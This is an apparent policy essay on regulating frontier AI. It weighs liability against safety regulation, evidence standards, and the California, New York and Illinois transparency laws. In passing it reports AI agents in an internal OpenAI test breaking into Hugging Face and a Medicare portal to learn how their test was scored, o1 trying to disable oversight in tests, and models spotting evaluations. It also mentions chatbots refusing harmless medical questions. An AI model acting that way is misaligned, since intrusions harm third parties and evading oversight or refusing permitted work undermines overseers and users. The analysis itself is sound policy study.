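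All three governments depend on foreign companies wanting access to their markets. The EU has the most influence because OpenAI would not easily give up 159 million search users. The Garante's continuing ban on DeepSeek for failing to engage with the GDPR has largely excluded the service from the Italian market. But blocking a product at home does not stop its developer from training or testing models abroad. Australia's hacking offences can apply to conduct abroad that causes access to a computer in Australia, but an Australian court would need American cooperation to try an OpenAI employee who stayed in California.

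The Medicare case also exposes a weakness that the European and British systems share. Suppose the agent had broken into a similar portal in Paris or London. A data protection authority would have had little to investigate, because the files apparently contained no personal data. Neither the DSA's duties for ChatGPT nor the Online Safety Act would have applied to an internal test. The EU's new product liability rules would not have helped either, because nobody was injured. Officials in London would have had to rely on the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which requires proof that somebody knew the access was unauthorised. Officials in Paris could also have used the EU's AI Act, a new law with duties specifically for developers of general-purpose models.

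## When to regulate: before harm or after it

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers before harm occurs, whereas tort and criminal law mostly apply afterwards. Economists compared these approaches long before frontier AI existed, and their work shows which facts about an industry matter when choosing between them.

### Shavell's four tests

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) compares tort liability with safety regulation on four points: whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for the harm it caused, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

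Liability is enough for somebody who cuts down a tree in his garden. He knows the tree better than any official does, can probably pay for his neighbour's garage if the tree lands on it, and couldn't hide the accident. Regulation is better suited to a factory that releases a carcinogen, because its victims may die decades later without ever learning the cause.

Shavell set out the mathematics in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm an accident would do. Society does best if the company chooses the x that minimises x + p(x) × h. But a company with assets y, facing a probability q that somebody sues, minimises

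x + p(x) × q × min(h, y).

Suppose an accident would cause $100 billion of harm, the developer can pay only $20 billion, and there is a 50% chance that anyone sues. The developer will take only as much care as it would to avoid a $10 billion loss.

Regulation avoids this problem because a company must meet the standard even if it is poor and nobody would sue. But in Shavell's model, the regulator cannot see how dangerous each company is, so it must set one standard for all of them. The best single standard suits a company of average danger, so safer companies spend too much on care and more dangerous ones spend too little.

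Developers know more about their models than any government does. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that they also know it earlier, and that some of their expertise is hard to pass on even if the law requires them to share information. On Shavell's test, this favours liability. But a developer can know more than the regulator and still know too little. Hugging Face, for example, noticed the July intrusion before OpenAI did. A regulator that tests several companies' models may also spot a danger they all share. Shavell considered the case of a risk that only the regulator understood, and found that regulation was better if companies badly underestimated it. A regulator with only a few developers to supervise could also examine each one separately instead of applying a uniform standard.

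Whether a developer can pay for the harm it causes depends on the size of the accident. A large developer can compensate a bereaved family or pay to repair a hacked server, but it could not pay for a catastrophe. As in the earlier insolvency example, that limit can make a worthwhile precaution unprofitable. A high stock-market valuation does little to solve this, because the shares would collapse just when victims needed the money. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that even a solvent developer may take too little care if it is racing for market share or its founders are overconfident. Trout has an interest in the conclusion, because he works for an AI underwriting company and recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophes. The race for market share is still a good reason for rules that bind every developer at once.

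Shavell argues that victims might not sue if they cannot trace the harm, if it appears only after many years, or if it is spread so thinly that no single victim would find a case worthwhile. The family of a dead chatbot user can usually identify the company, although *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) points out that such suits take years, during which the company can release several new models. The agent break-ins are less likely to lead to a damages claim. Hugging Face decided not to sue, and Australian officials did not know about the Medicare intrusion until OpenAI told them. If a model gave millions of people slightly worse medical advice, its developer might never be sued.

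Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts have no work to do until somebody is hurt, while a regulator must pay its inspectors every year. That advantage is smaller for frontier AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* expects enforcement to be cheaper and reviews more thorough when there are only a few developers to check, and one lawsuit over a model's design can require a lot of expert evidence. However, the regulator would have to compete with the developers for specialists.

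By these tests, liability is better suited to injuries to identifiable users, and regulation to catastrophes, hidden intrusions and harm spread thinly across many people. The same model can cause all of these, so a government has good reason to use both.

### Why liability and regulation can work together

Shavell's model supports requiring companies both to meet a minimum standard and to pay for any harm they cause. The regulator can then set the standard lower than it otherwise would, because the threat of liability makes the more dangerous companies do more than the minimum.

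In his numerical example, companies would cause from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm in an accident, with each amount equally likely. If the regulator could not rely on liability, it would require every company to spend $86.12 on care.

| Company's assets | Chance that somebody sues | Better if used alone | Best minimum if used with liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
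| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

For companies with $70,000 or $80,000 in assets, combining regulation and liability works better than either policy alone. For those with $60,000, liability is so weak that no company does more than the minimum, so adding it to regulation achieves nothing. The same may be true for a developer whose accident would cause damage far greater than its assets.

*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) reaches a similar result without assuming that anyone goes bankrupt or escapes a suit. It models negligence when a company can't predict how much care a court will demand. The company chooses the level of care x that minimises C(x) + A(x) × R(x), where C is the cost of care, A is the expected cost of accidents and R is the probability that a court will find its care inadequate.

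If a company is only slightly unsure what standard of care a court will apply, it takes a little more care than is ideal, because the extra care greatly reduces its risk of being found liable. If it is very unsure, a little more care barely reduces that risk, and it may escape liability with much less, so it takes too little. A legal minimum standard of care corrects this shortfall. Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example of great uncertainty, and frontier AI is a good modern example because developers have no agreed safety code.

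A legal minimum makes things worse if companies are already too careful, which could happen if they expect juries to demand more care than is ideal. For example, a company that expects to face grieving parents in court might already have its chatbot refuse harmless medical questions. The case for a minimum is therefore stronger for containment during hacking tests, where a developer has little idea what a court would require and may never be sued.

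Standards can also help courts. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that a judge may treat even a voluntary framework, such as the one on AI risk from the US standards agency NIST, as evidence of reasonable practice. It also argues that courts will struggle to establish what caused an accident unless developers keep thorough records of how they built their models.

Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objected that Shavell's result depends on courts repeatedly making the same mistake. If only one victim in 20 sues, a court could correct for this by awarding 20 times the damages. Schmitz showed that with this correction, and with equally wealthy companies, combining liability and regulation is never better than using one alone. But he also found that the combination can help when wealth varies, because regulation controls the poorer companies and liability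 the richer ones. His objection is therefore weaker in practice for frontier AI developers, which range from Google to start-ups. Constitutional limits on punitive awards would also make it hard for American courts to multiply damages by 20.

Money cannot fully compensate victims for some harms, such as death, which is another reason to combine liability with safety regulation. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that negligence law alone can be inefficient in these cases, and that adding safety rules may be best.

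Not everyone wants both regulation and lawsuits. In *Litigation and Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) modelled activities that benefit society more than they benefit the company, assuming that courts and regulators both make mistakes. They found that replacing lawsuits with regulation may be efficient if the activity's benefits to society exceed the expected harm from too little care. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a private version, in which developers that accepted private oversight would be protected from tort suits over users' misuse of their models. They would remain liable under statutes such as consumer-protection law, and for harm from their own use of a model, so the protection would not cover OpenAI's July tests.

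The exchange is easier to defend for small harms than for catastrophes, because nobody can be very confident that a model's benefits exceed its expected harm when that harm can't be estimated. It also assumes that the oversight works, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated rules cannot anticipate harms that appear only after people start using a system. Supporters of strict regulation can accept this point. *Certified Safe* (2024), for example, argues for requiring government approval of frontier models but would keep liability as well.

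### Acting before the facts are in

A government that wants a safety standard must still decide when to write it. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that when a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the early days of motoring that thought the car's most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

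Trout calls frontier AI a classic case of Collingridge's dilemma, but the dilemma applies more to some models than to others, because some are easier to withdraw. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours. Downloaded weights are much harder to withdraw, and so is a hosted model once hospitals and banks cannot operate without it.

Collingridge preferred technologies that people could introduce gradually and change cheaply, so that mistakes came to light early and did limited damage. He did not conclude that governments should ban whatever they don't understand. For an AI developer, his approach might mean releasing a model to a few customers first and keeping the ability to withdraw it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes a related view. It argues from the history of the internet that early choices are hard to reverse,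 and recommends policies that produce evidence, such as publication requirements, outside evaluations and incident reports.

Supporters of the precautionary principle would regulate sooner. Governments adopted a moderate version of the principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. It states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions require a developer to prove that its product is safe before anyone may use it.

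In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised the stronger versions of the precautionary principle. He argued that precautions carry their own risks, so a government that took the principle literally would have to forbid the precaution as well as the product. For example, if a regulator delays a model that diagnoses cancer, some patients may die because of the delay. Japan shut down its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident of 2011. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in 2019 that the resulting rise in electricity prices killed more people than the accident, because people used less heating. Sunstein still favoured special precautions against catastrophes, even when nobody can calculate their probability, provided that governments also consider the precautions' drawbacks.

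Adam Thierer, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should by default be free to try new technologies without asking first, and that society should deal with problems as they arise, through lawsuits, consumer protection and changes in people's habits. His main evidence is the commercial internet, which grew quickly under light American regulation in the 1990s and produced services that no official could have planned. Approval requirements can also protect established companies, which can afford more lawyers than their new rivals.

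Thierer's approach relies on remedies after harm, so it works only where those remedies do. It works reasonably well for a chatbot that injures its user, because the family can sue, but badly for an agent that breaks into a computer when no human intended the access and the victim does not want to go to court. Thierer makes an exception for harm that is immediate, catastrophic and irreversible, so his disagreement with Sunstein on frontier AI is partly about how likely such harm is and how much proof a government should require before it acts.

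### A two-year example

An example with invented figures shows what a government gains by gathering evidence first. Suppose a new kind of model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case it would cause $25 billion of harm a year. Binding rules would prevent all the harm but cost $3 billion a year. A disclosure requirement would cost only $0.3 billion a year and reveal after the first year whether the danger was real. The government could then impose binding rules for the second year if needed.

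| Policy | Calculation | Expected cost over two years | If the first-year loss is $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules now | 3 + 3 | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| Wait | 10% × (25 + 25) | $5 billion | $22.5 billion |
| Disclosure first | 0.3 + 0.3 + 10% × (25 + 3) | $3.4 billion | $20.9 billion |

If the first-year loss is $25 billion, disclosure is the cheapest policy. There is a 90% chance that the danger is not real, in which case the government never pays for binding rules. If the danger is real, disclosure prevents the second year's loss.

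With a first-year loss of $200 billion, disclosure is still $1.6 billion cheaper than waiting, but it costs more than three times as much as binding rules because the information comes too late to reduce that loss. Binding rules become the better choice once the possible first-year loss exceeds $51 billion.

The best choice also depends on the probability of danger. With the original $25 billion loss, disclosure is cheapest if the chance of danger is between about 3% and 19%. Below that range, waiting is cheaper, and above it, the government should impose binding rules at once.

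Disclosure would cost less than waiting only if it revealed a real danger at least about 27% of the time and the legislature responded within a year. If the legislature took longer, the public would pay for disclosure and still suffer both years of harm, at an expected cost of $5.6 billion.

The case for disclosure is weaker if harm is easy to notice. The table's figures are calculated as if a government that waits learns nothing from the first year. If the harm itself alerted officials and they imposed rules for the second year, waiting would cost $2.8 billion, less than disclosure. Officials would probably notice if a model shut down a hospital, but the Medicare break-in did not alert them.

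A government could also combine disclosure with binding rules for the first year, then drop the rules if the danger turned out not to be real. This would cost $3.9 billion whether the possible first-year loss was $25 billion or $200 billion. With this option available, disclosure alone would be the best choice only if that loss was below $30 billion. But the calculation assumes that the rules work perfectly, that tests can reveal the danger while the rules are preventing it, and that the government would drop rules it no longer needed. It also treats a 10% chance of losing $200 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $20 billion. Many people would pay extra to avoid the gamble, especially if the loss included lives.

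Disclosure before the harm is the cheapest policy. If developers' reports revealed the danger before the first year began, the expected cost would be $1.2 billion, even with the larger loss. For a model that a company never plans to release, the company would have to report before deploying it internally. At OpenAI in July, a report of the test results would have come too late, because the agents did the damage during the test. To be useful, a report would have had to describe, before the test started, how OpenAI planned to contain the agents.

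## How much evidence a rule should need

The two-year example starts from a 10% chance that a new kind of model is dangerous. No government has such a reliable figure for a real model, so legislators have to decide how much evidence to demand before they act. In 2024, disagreement over this helped defeat California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of very large models to take precautions against catastrophes. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes an open letter from Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress, who told Governor Gavin Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Newsom vetoed the bill, writing that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

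### What counts as evidence

People in this debate agree that evidence matters but disagree about which kinds count. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of earlier computer systems. He thought talk of marginal risk still consisted mostly of research questions and hypotheticals. In 2024, a group of 17 researchers proposed a less strict test, asking for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policies.

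Most of that group later signed *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which treats disagreement among experts as a reason to gather evidence faster. *Experts call for science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Beckwith, 2025) reports the signatories' observation that policy fields differ in what they count as credible evidence. In medicine, for example, regulators often expect randomised trials.

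After his veto, Newsom commissioned the California report from Bommasani and colleagues, who published the final version in June 2025. They think the science of testing AI is too immature for medicine's standard. They accept observed harm as evidence, but also simulations, comparisons with earlier technologies and adversarial testing, in which experts try to make a system misbehave. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage.

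Physicists had a good theory of nuclear fission before the first nuclear test in 1945, yet the Los Alamos scientists' bets on the size of the explosion ranged from nothing to 45,000 tons of TNT. AI researchers have a harder problem because they have no comparable theory of when a model will misbehave. They do have test results. For example, OpenAI's o1 tried to disable its oversight in 5% of runs when testers led it to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down. The testers built the scenario to provoke this behaviour, so the result shows that the model could do it, but the 5% figure doesn't estimate how often it would happen in ordinary use.

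### The evidence dilemma

More than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, advised on the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, which arises because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may adopt ineffective or even harmful measures that could become entrenched, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may expose society to serious damage. The 2025 edition went further, warning that a sudden leap in abilities during the wait could make the risk impossible to reduce.

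This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but Collingridge worried mainly that the technology would become entrenched, and here a bad rule can become entrenched too. The International AI Safety Report recommends no policies and doesn't say which mistake is worse.

The International AI Safety Report found robust evidence on AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities, but for risks that depend on future abilities it had to rely on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Better testing may not close this gap soon, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed before release. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. In October 2025, nine months after the first edition, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they were already publishing an update.

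### Why demanding proof can hide a risk

Casper and his co-authors argue that a high standard of proof will lead governments to systematically neglect some risks, because the available evidence is biased. One cause is selective disclosure. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure. Researchers can easily spot a model that insults an ethnic group, but it takes much more work to detect subtler associations in how the model describes people. New kinds of failure leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made engineers' warnings easier to dismiss.

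The industry also produces much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 researchers who called for evidence-based policy in 2024 had commercial ties that their article did not disclose. One was a vice-president at Meta, and others had founded AI or data companies. The article's website later carried a general note about unlisted affiliations that did not name the companies.

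So the evidence is incomplete, but the missing evidence would not necessarily be alarming. Some biases exaggerate the danger. A developer may gain publicity by describing its model as dangerously powerful, safety organisations raise money from worried people, and journalists rarely report on a model that behaved well. Commercial ties also don't predict what a researcher will conclude. Fei-Fei Li, one of the five, went on to co-lead the California report, which favours disclosure requirements.

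Casper and colleagues argue that industries have historically used demands for proof to delay regulation. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965, during the debate on tobacco, "We should take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence." They compare this with Lofgren's letter, which does sound similar. But the doctor was wrong because strong evidence already existed, as the US Surgeon General had linked smoking to lung cancer the year before. In 2024 Lofgren was right that nobody had observed mass casualties from an AI model. A demand for proof is a delaying tactic if the speaker is ignoring proof or preventing others from gathering it, and similar wording can't establish that the speaker is doing either.

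### Fifteen ways to produce evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* usefully distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because process rules produce the missing information.

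They list 15 goals. Governments would set up AI institutes to research risks and evaluate systems. Developers would register their most capable models, including those meant only for internal use, and document each model's intended behaviour, risks, security, use of computing power and shutdown procedures. Developers would also assess the risks, have an independent party assess them too, plan how to reduce them, and monitor the model after release. The public would see these documents with sensitive parts removed, and the authorities would see the full versions. Courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors. The remaining goals are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and prompt reporting of serious incidents.

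Casper and colleagues also checked how many of these goals seven jurisdictions had met by February 2025. In this tally of their results, a goal counts as unmet if the measure that would meet it had been proposed but had not become law.

| Jurisdiction | Fully met | Partly met | Unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 14 |
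| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The comparison is now a historical baseline, because several legislatures have since passed transparency laws. It also gives having a research institute the same weight as requiring developers to report incidents. Canada, Britain and the United States each met only the institute goal, and none required developers to report anything on the list.

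No jurisdiction gave courts an express power to compare developers' documents. But American judges already consider industry practice in negligence cases, so the main thing they lack is the documents. Liability alone may discourage companies from creating them. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice to companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the record in court, as happened to Ford in a 1981 case about the Pinto's fuel tank. A duty to keep records would stop companies from following such advice.

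Casper and colleagues call the burden of registration "practically negligible" and note that the leading developers have already promised some of the more burdensome steps, such as risk assessments. Their argument is persuasive for registration and incident reports, but less so for independent assessments, which require outsiders with scarce skills and access to a secret model, and for labelling, which changes the product itself. Process rules also don't make a bad test safe. Even if OpenAI had registered the model it was testing in July 2026 and documented the whole plan, the agents could still have escaped.

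### What California took from history

The California report proposes a "trust but verify" approach, which would rely on developers' expertise but require them to publish information that outsiders can check. It would protect whistleblowers and independent testers for the same reason. The report supports this approach with three historical cases.

The first concerns the internet, whose designers built it for a small community of people who trusted one another. Researchers warned about security early, and a 1976 article counted 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. Little changed, and in 1988 Robert Morris's worm reached between 5% and 10% of connected machines in a day. Convicting Morris did not fix the weaknesses the worm had exploited. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should build in safety early, and that without specific legislation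 courts will apply existing law piecemeal.

The report's second historical example is tobacco. A 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. The manufacturers' own research confirmed the danger, but in public they emphasised uncertainty and paid for research that would prolong the argument. The first federal warning on cigarette packets came in 1966. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with the states for an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. The report concludes from this that companies should have to disclose what they know about risks, and that somebody independent should check what they disclose.

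In the energy industry, the warnings came from forecasts. A 1968 study commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's scientists later modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. This history supports the report's view that a good simulation is evidence even before the harm appears, and it strengthens the case for outside assessment.

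The report gives shorter examples of regulation that worked. Regulators re-evaluate pesticides as knowledge improves and can grant emergency exemptions. Builders follow detailed codes and still put up houses every day. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in new cars from 1968. In 1984, most Americans still opposed laws requiring people to wear them, but belts have since saved thousands of lives a year without making cars less useful.

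### Where the comparisons fail

Bommasani and colleagues do not claim that AI companies share the tobacco companies' motives. They also note that a country can regulate cigarettes or buildings within its own borders more easily than software, and that nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society the way a smoker can quit.

Tobacco companies hid evidence that their product was already killing people. There is no sign that AI developers have secret proof of a coming catastrophe, and several of them publish warnings about their own models. The tobacco comparison fits incidents better than forecasts, because a developer may well know about an accident that nobody else has noticed. Cigarettes also changed slowly, so a ten-year study still described the product on sale, whereas a developer may have replaced a model before researchers finish studying its effects. It is therefore unreasonable to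 demand long-term proof about each model, but a rule based on one model's failures may not suit the next.

Energy is a better comparison for the use of forecasts, but climate scientists could build on well-understood physics and a long record of measurements. A forecast that an AI model will escape human control has neither. AI should be easier to regulate in one respect, though, because only a few companies train the most capable models, while billions of people burn fuel.

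The choice of cases also matters, because tobacco, climate change and internet security are famous as cases where the people who worried were right. In 1975, at Asilomar in California, biologists worried that genetic engineering might create dangerous organisms, and the US government issued strict safety guidelines the next year. The feared accidents did not happen, and officials relaxed the guidelines within a few years. Research flourished despite the early caution, which shows that an early rule does less damage if officials can easily loosen it.

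### The case for a high bar

A serious argument for requiring strong evidence is that rules could otherwise rest on speculation. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. If its yearly probability is 0.1%, a government could justify spending up to $100 billion a year to prevent it. If the probability is 0.001%, the limit is $1 billion. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that there are no past data to calibrate such estimates. A legislator who accepts the estimates anyway can justify almost any rule by assuming a larger loss, and the companies and users who pay for the rule cannot prove the estimate wrong.

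Early rules can also lock in the wrong standard. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. If a legislature had required a licence for every model that capable, the requirement would now cover models that run on a phone. SB 1047 used a different measure, the computing power used to train a model, which has also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after the initial training, which a training compute threshold can miss. Casper and colleagues reply that a poor threshold does little harm if it triggers only paperwork. A poor threshold would be much harder to defend if it triggered a ban.

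Finally, the companies with the most at stake have the most reason to influence an early rule. The California report's own tobacco case shows this. Manufacturers lobbied for a single, cautiously worded warning on each packet and fought stronger ones, including a skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. The federal law that required the warning also stopped states from requiring anything stronger on the packet. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that a later version of the law barred some claims by smokers that manufacturers had failed to warn them.

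This example weakens the claim that process rules have little downside, because the warning label was a process rule. The harm came from the provision that displaced state law, and a legislature can leave that provision out. The objections about speculation and bad standards are strongest against bans and licences. They are much weaker against a duty to report accidents, which does little harm if the feared danger turns out not to be real.

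### Who supplies the evidence to regulators

Federal agencies in the United States usually have to invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider them before finalizing it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found that companies' comments did not contain the most evidence, which may count against the idea that companies use superior knowledge to dominate this process. The researchers gathered 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and kept 2,664 after removing short comments and mass mailings. They used a language model to extract the citations, and roughly one in five of its extractions was wrong on a hand-labelled sample.

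In comments of typical length, businesses included about four citations and universities nearly ten. Government bodies and civil society groups also cited more than twice as much as businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations, which often represent these businesses, cited about three times as many legal sources as individual companies did. About 42% of all the research cited had not yet been peer reviewed, with no significant difference between the groups.

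Businesses were not unusually likely to cite their own work. Thirty-eight of the 779 commenters in that part of the analysis made 55% of the self-citations, and those 38 included more civil society groups than businesses.

Tran and colleagues see a conflict between industry's calls for evidence-based policy and how little evidence it submits. That goes slightly too far, because they did not check whether the companies that make those calls are the ones that cite least. Citation counts are also a poor measure of quality. A regulator could learn more from one company's unpublished test results than from ten references to public articles, and the researchers excluded supplementary attachments, which might contain some such material. They also could not measure what effect the comments had, though earlier research they review suggests that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules.

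Their findings make it less plausible that companies use comments to swamp regulators with technical material. The more likely problem in this procedure is that companies withhold what they know. Inviting comments cannot fix that, because nobody has to respond.

### What the incidents of 2026 settled

Yoshua Bengio, chair of the International AI Safety Report, said in February 2026 that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

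That incident confirmed several warnings. The International AI Safety Report had said that models were finding more loopholes in their evaluations, and the agents attacked another company mainly to learn how their own test was scored. The California report had called for oversight of internal testing, not only released products, and the attack came from an internal test. Most of the losses of control that OpenAI reported to California's attorney general had not been public, which supports the warning about selective disclosure. OpenAI did, however, publish far more about the July attack than Microsoft did about Bing Chat.

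Even Casado's test is now easier to meet for this kind of risk, because OpenAI's agents worked out their own method of attack, a danger earlier software did not pose. Morris's worm also spread further than he intended, and it disrupted far more computers, but he wrote its method of attack himself. Legislators no longer need a forecast to justify rules on how developers contain agents during tests.

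Other warnings remain untested. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation with no clear path to regaining it, and in February they judged that current systems could not cause one. The July agents did not cause one either, because OpenAI could contain them once it knew whose they were. Lofgren's statement about mass casualties is also still true. The incidents also do not show how likely something worse is.

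The evidence on biological weapons is especially hard to interpret. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. No biological attack aided by a model is publicly known. The safeguards may have worked, the models may be less useful to a novice than the tests suggested, or nobody may have seriously tried.

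## Transparency laws: what they require and what they miss

Three American states and the European Union now require frontier developers to document dangers and report serious incidents, which is roughly what Casper and Bommasani's groups recommended. California was the first of the three states, when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 left out much of the earlier bill, including, according to the law firm ZwillGen, annual outside audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the ability to shut a model down completely. New York and Illinois then borrowed most of California's text but restored the 72-hour deadline, and Illinois also restored audits.

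The state laws are about catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. It therefore doesn't cover a chatbot that encourages one teenager to kill himself, however careless its developer was, and his family has to rely on tort law.

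### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any company that trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A company whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large" frontier developer and has many more duties. Neither threshold depends on release, so the law can cover models that are never released.

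Large developers must publish a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The plan must describe how the company decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what precautions it then takes, how it uses outside testers, how it protects model weights and how it manages the risks of internal use. The company, not the state, decides which abilities are too dangerous and which precautions are enough, but it must then follow its own plan. It can change the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

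A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. A smaller company's report can be very short, because it only has to cover matters such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and explain how far outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in the system card, a technical document commonly published with a new model.

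Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office keeps these summaries confidential.

All frontier developers, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

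- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

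SB 53 gives special protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. They can report the company to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that it is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger to the public. If the company punishes an employee and she shows that her report contributed to the decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the complaint. Employees in other roles have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

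These employees can sue over retaliation, but National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that private parties cannot sue over the company's other breaches. Only the attorney general can do so, seeking up to $1 million per violation. The penalty section applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that hides a critical safety incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

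### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act began as a stronger bill. It would have barred developers from releasing models they had found to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm (MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*). It also allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones (IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 (BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026)). The amended act drops the ban on release and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

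New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's definitions of a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident, but its 72-hour reporting period begins once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a company can't delay its report until it has finished investigating. The act does not include California's whistleblower protections. It also exempts universities' research and, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out, covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

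Large developers must register with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, name their main owners and pay for the office's work. The office has no stated power to refuse a company whose model it considers dangerous, so registration isn't a licence. Pozza, Scott and White point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the office can make rules. The act specifically lets it consider further reporting requirements, so New York could correct some of the law's weaknesses without another vote in the legislature. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power.

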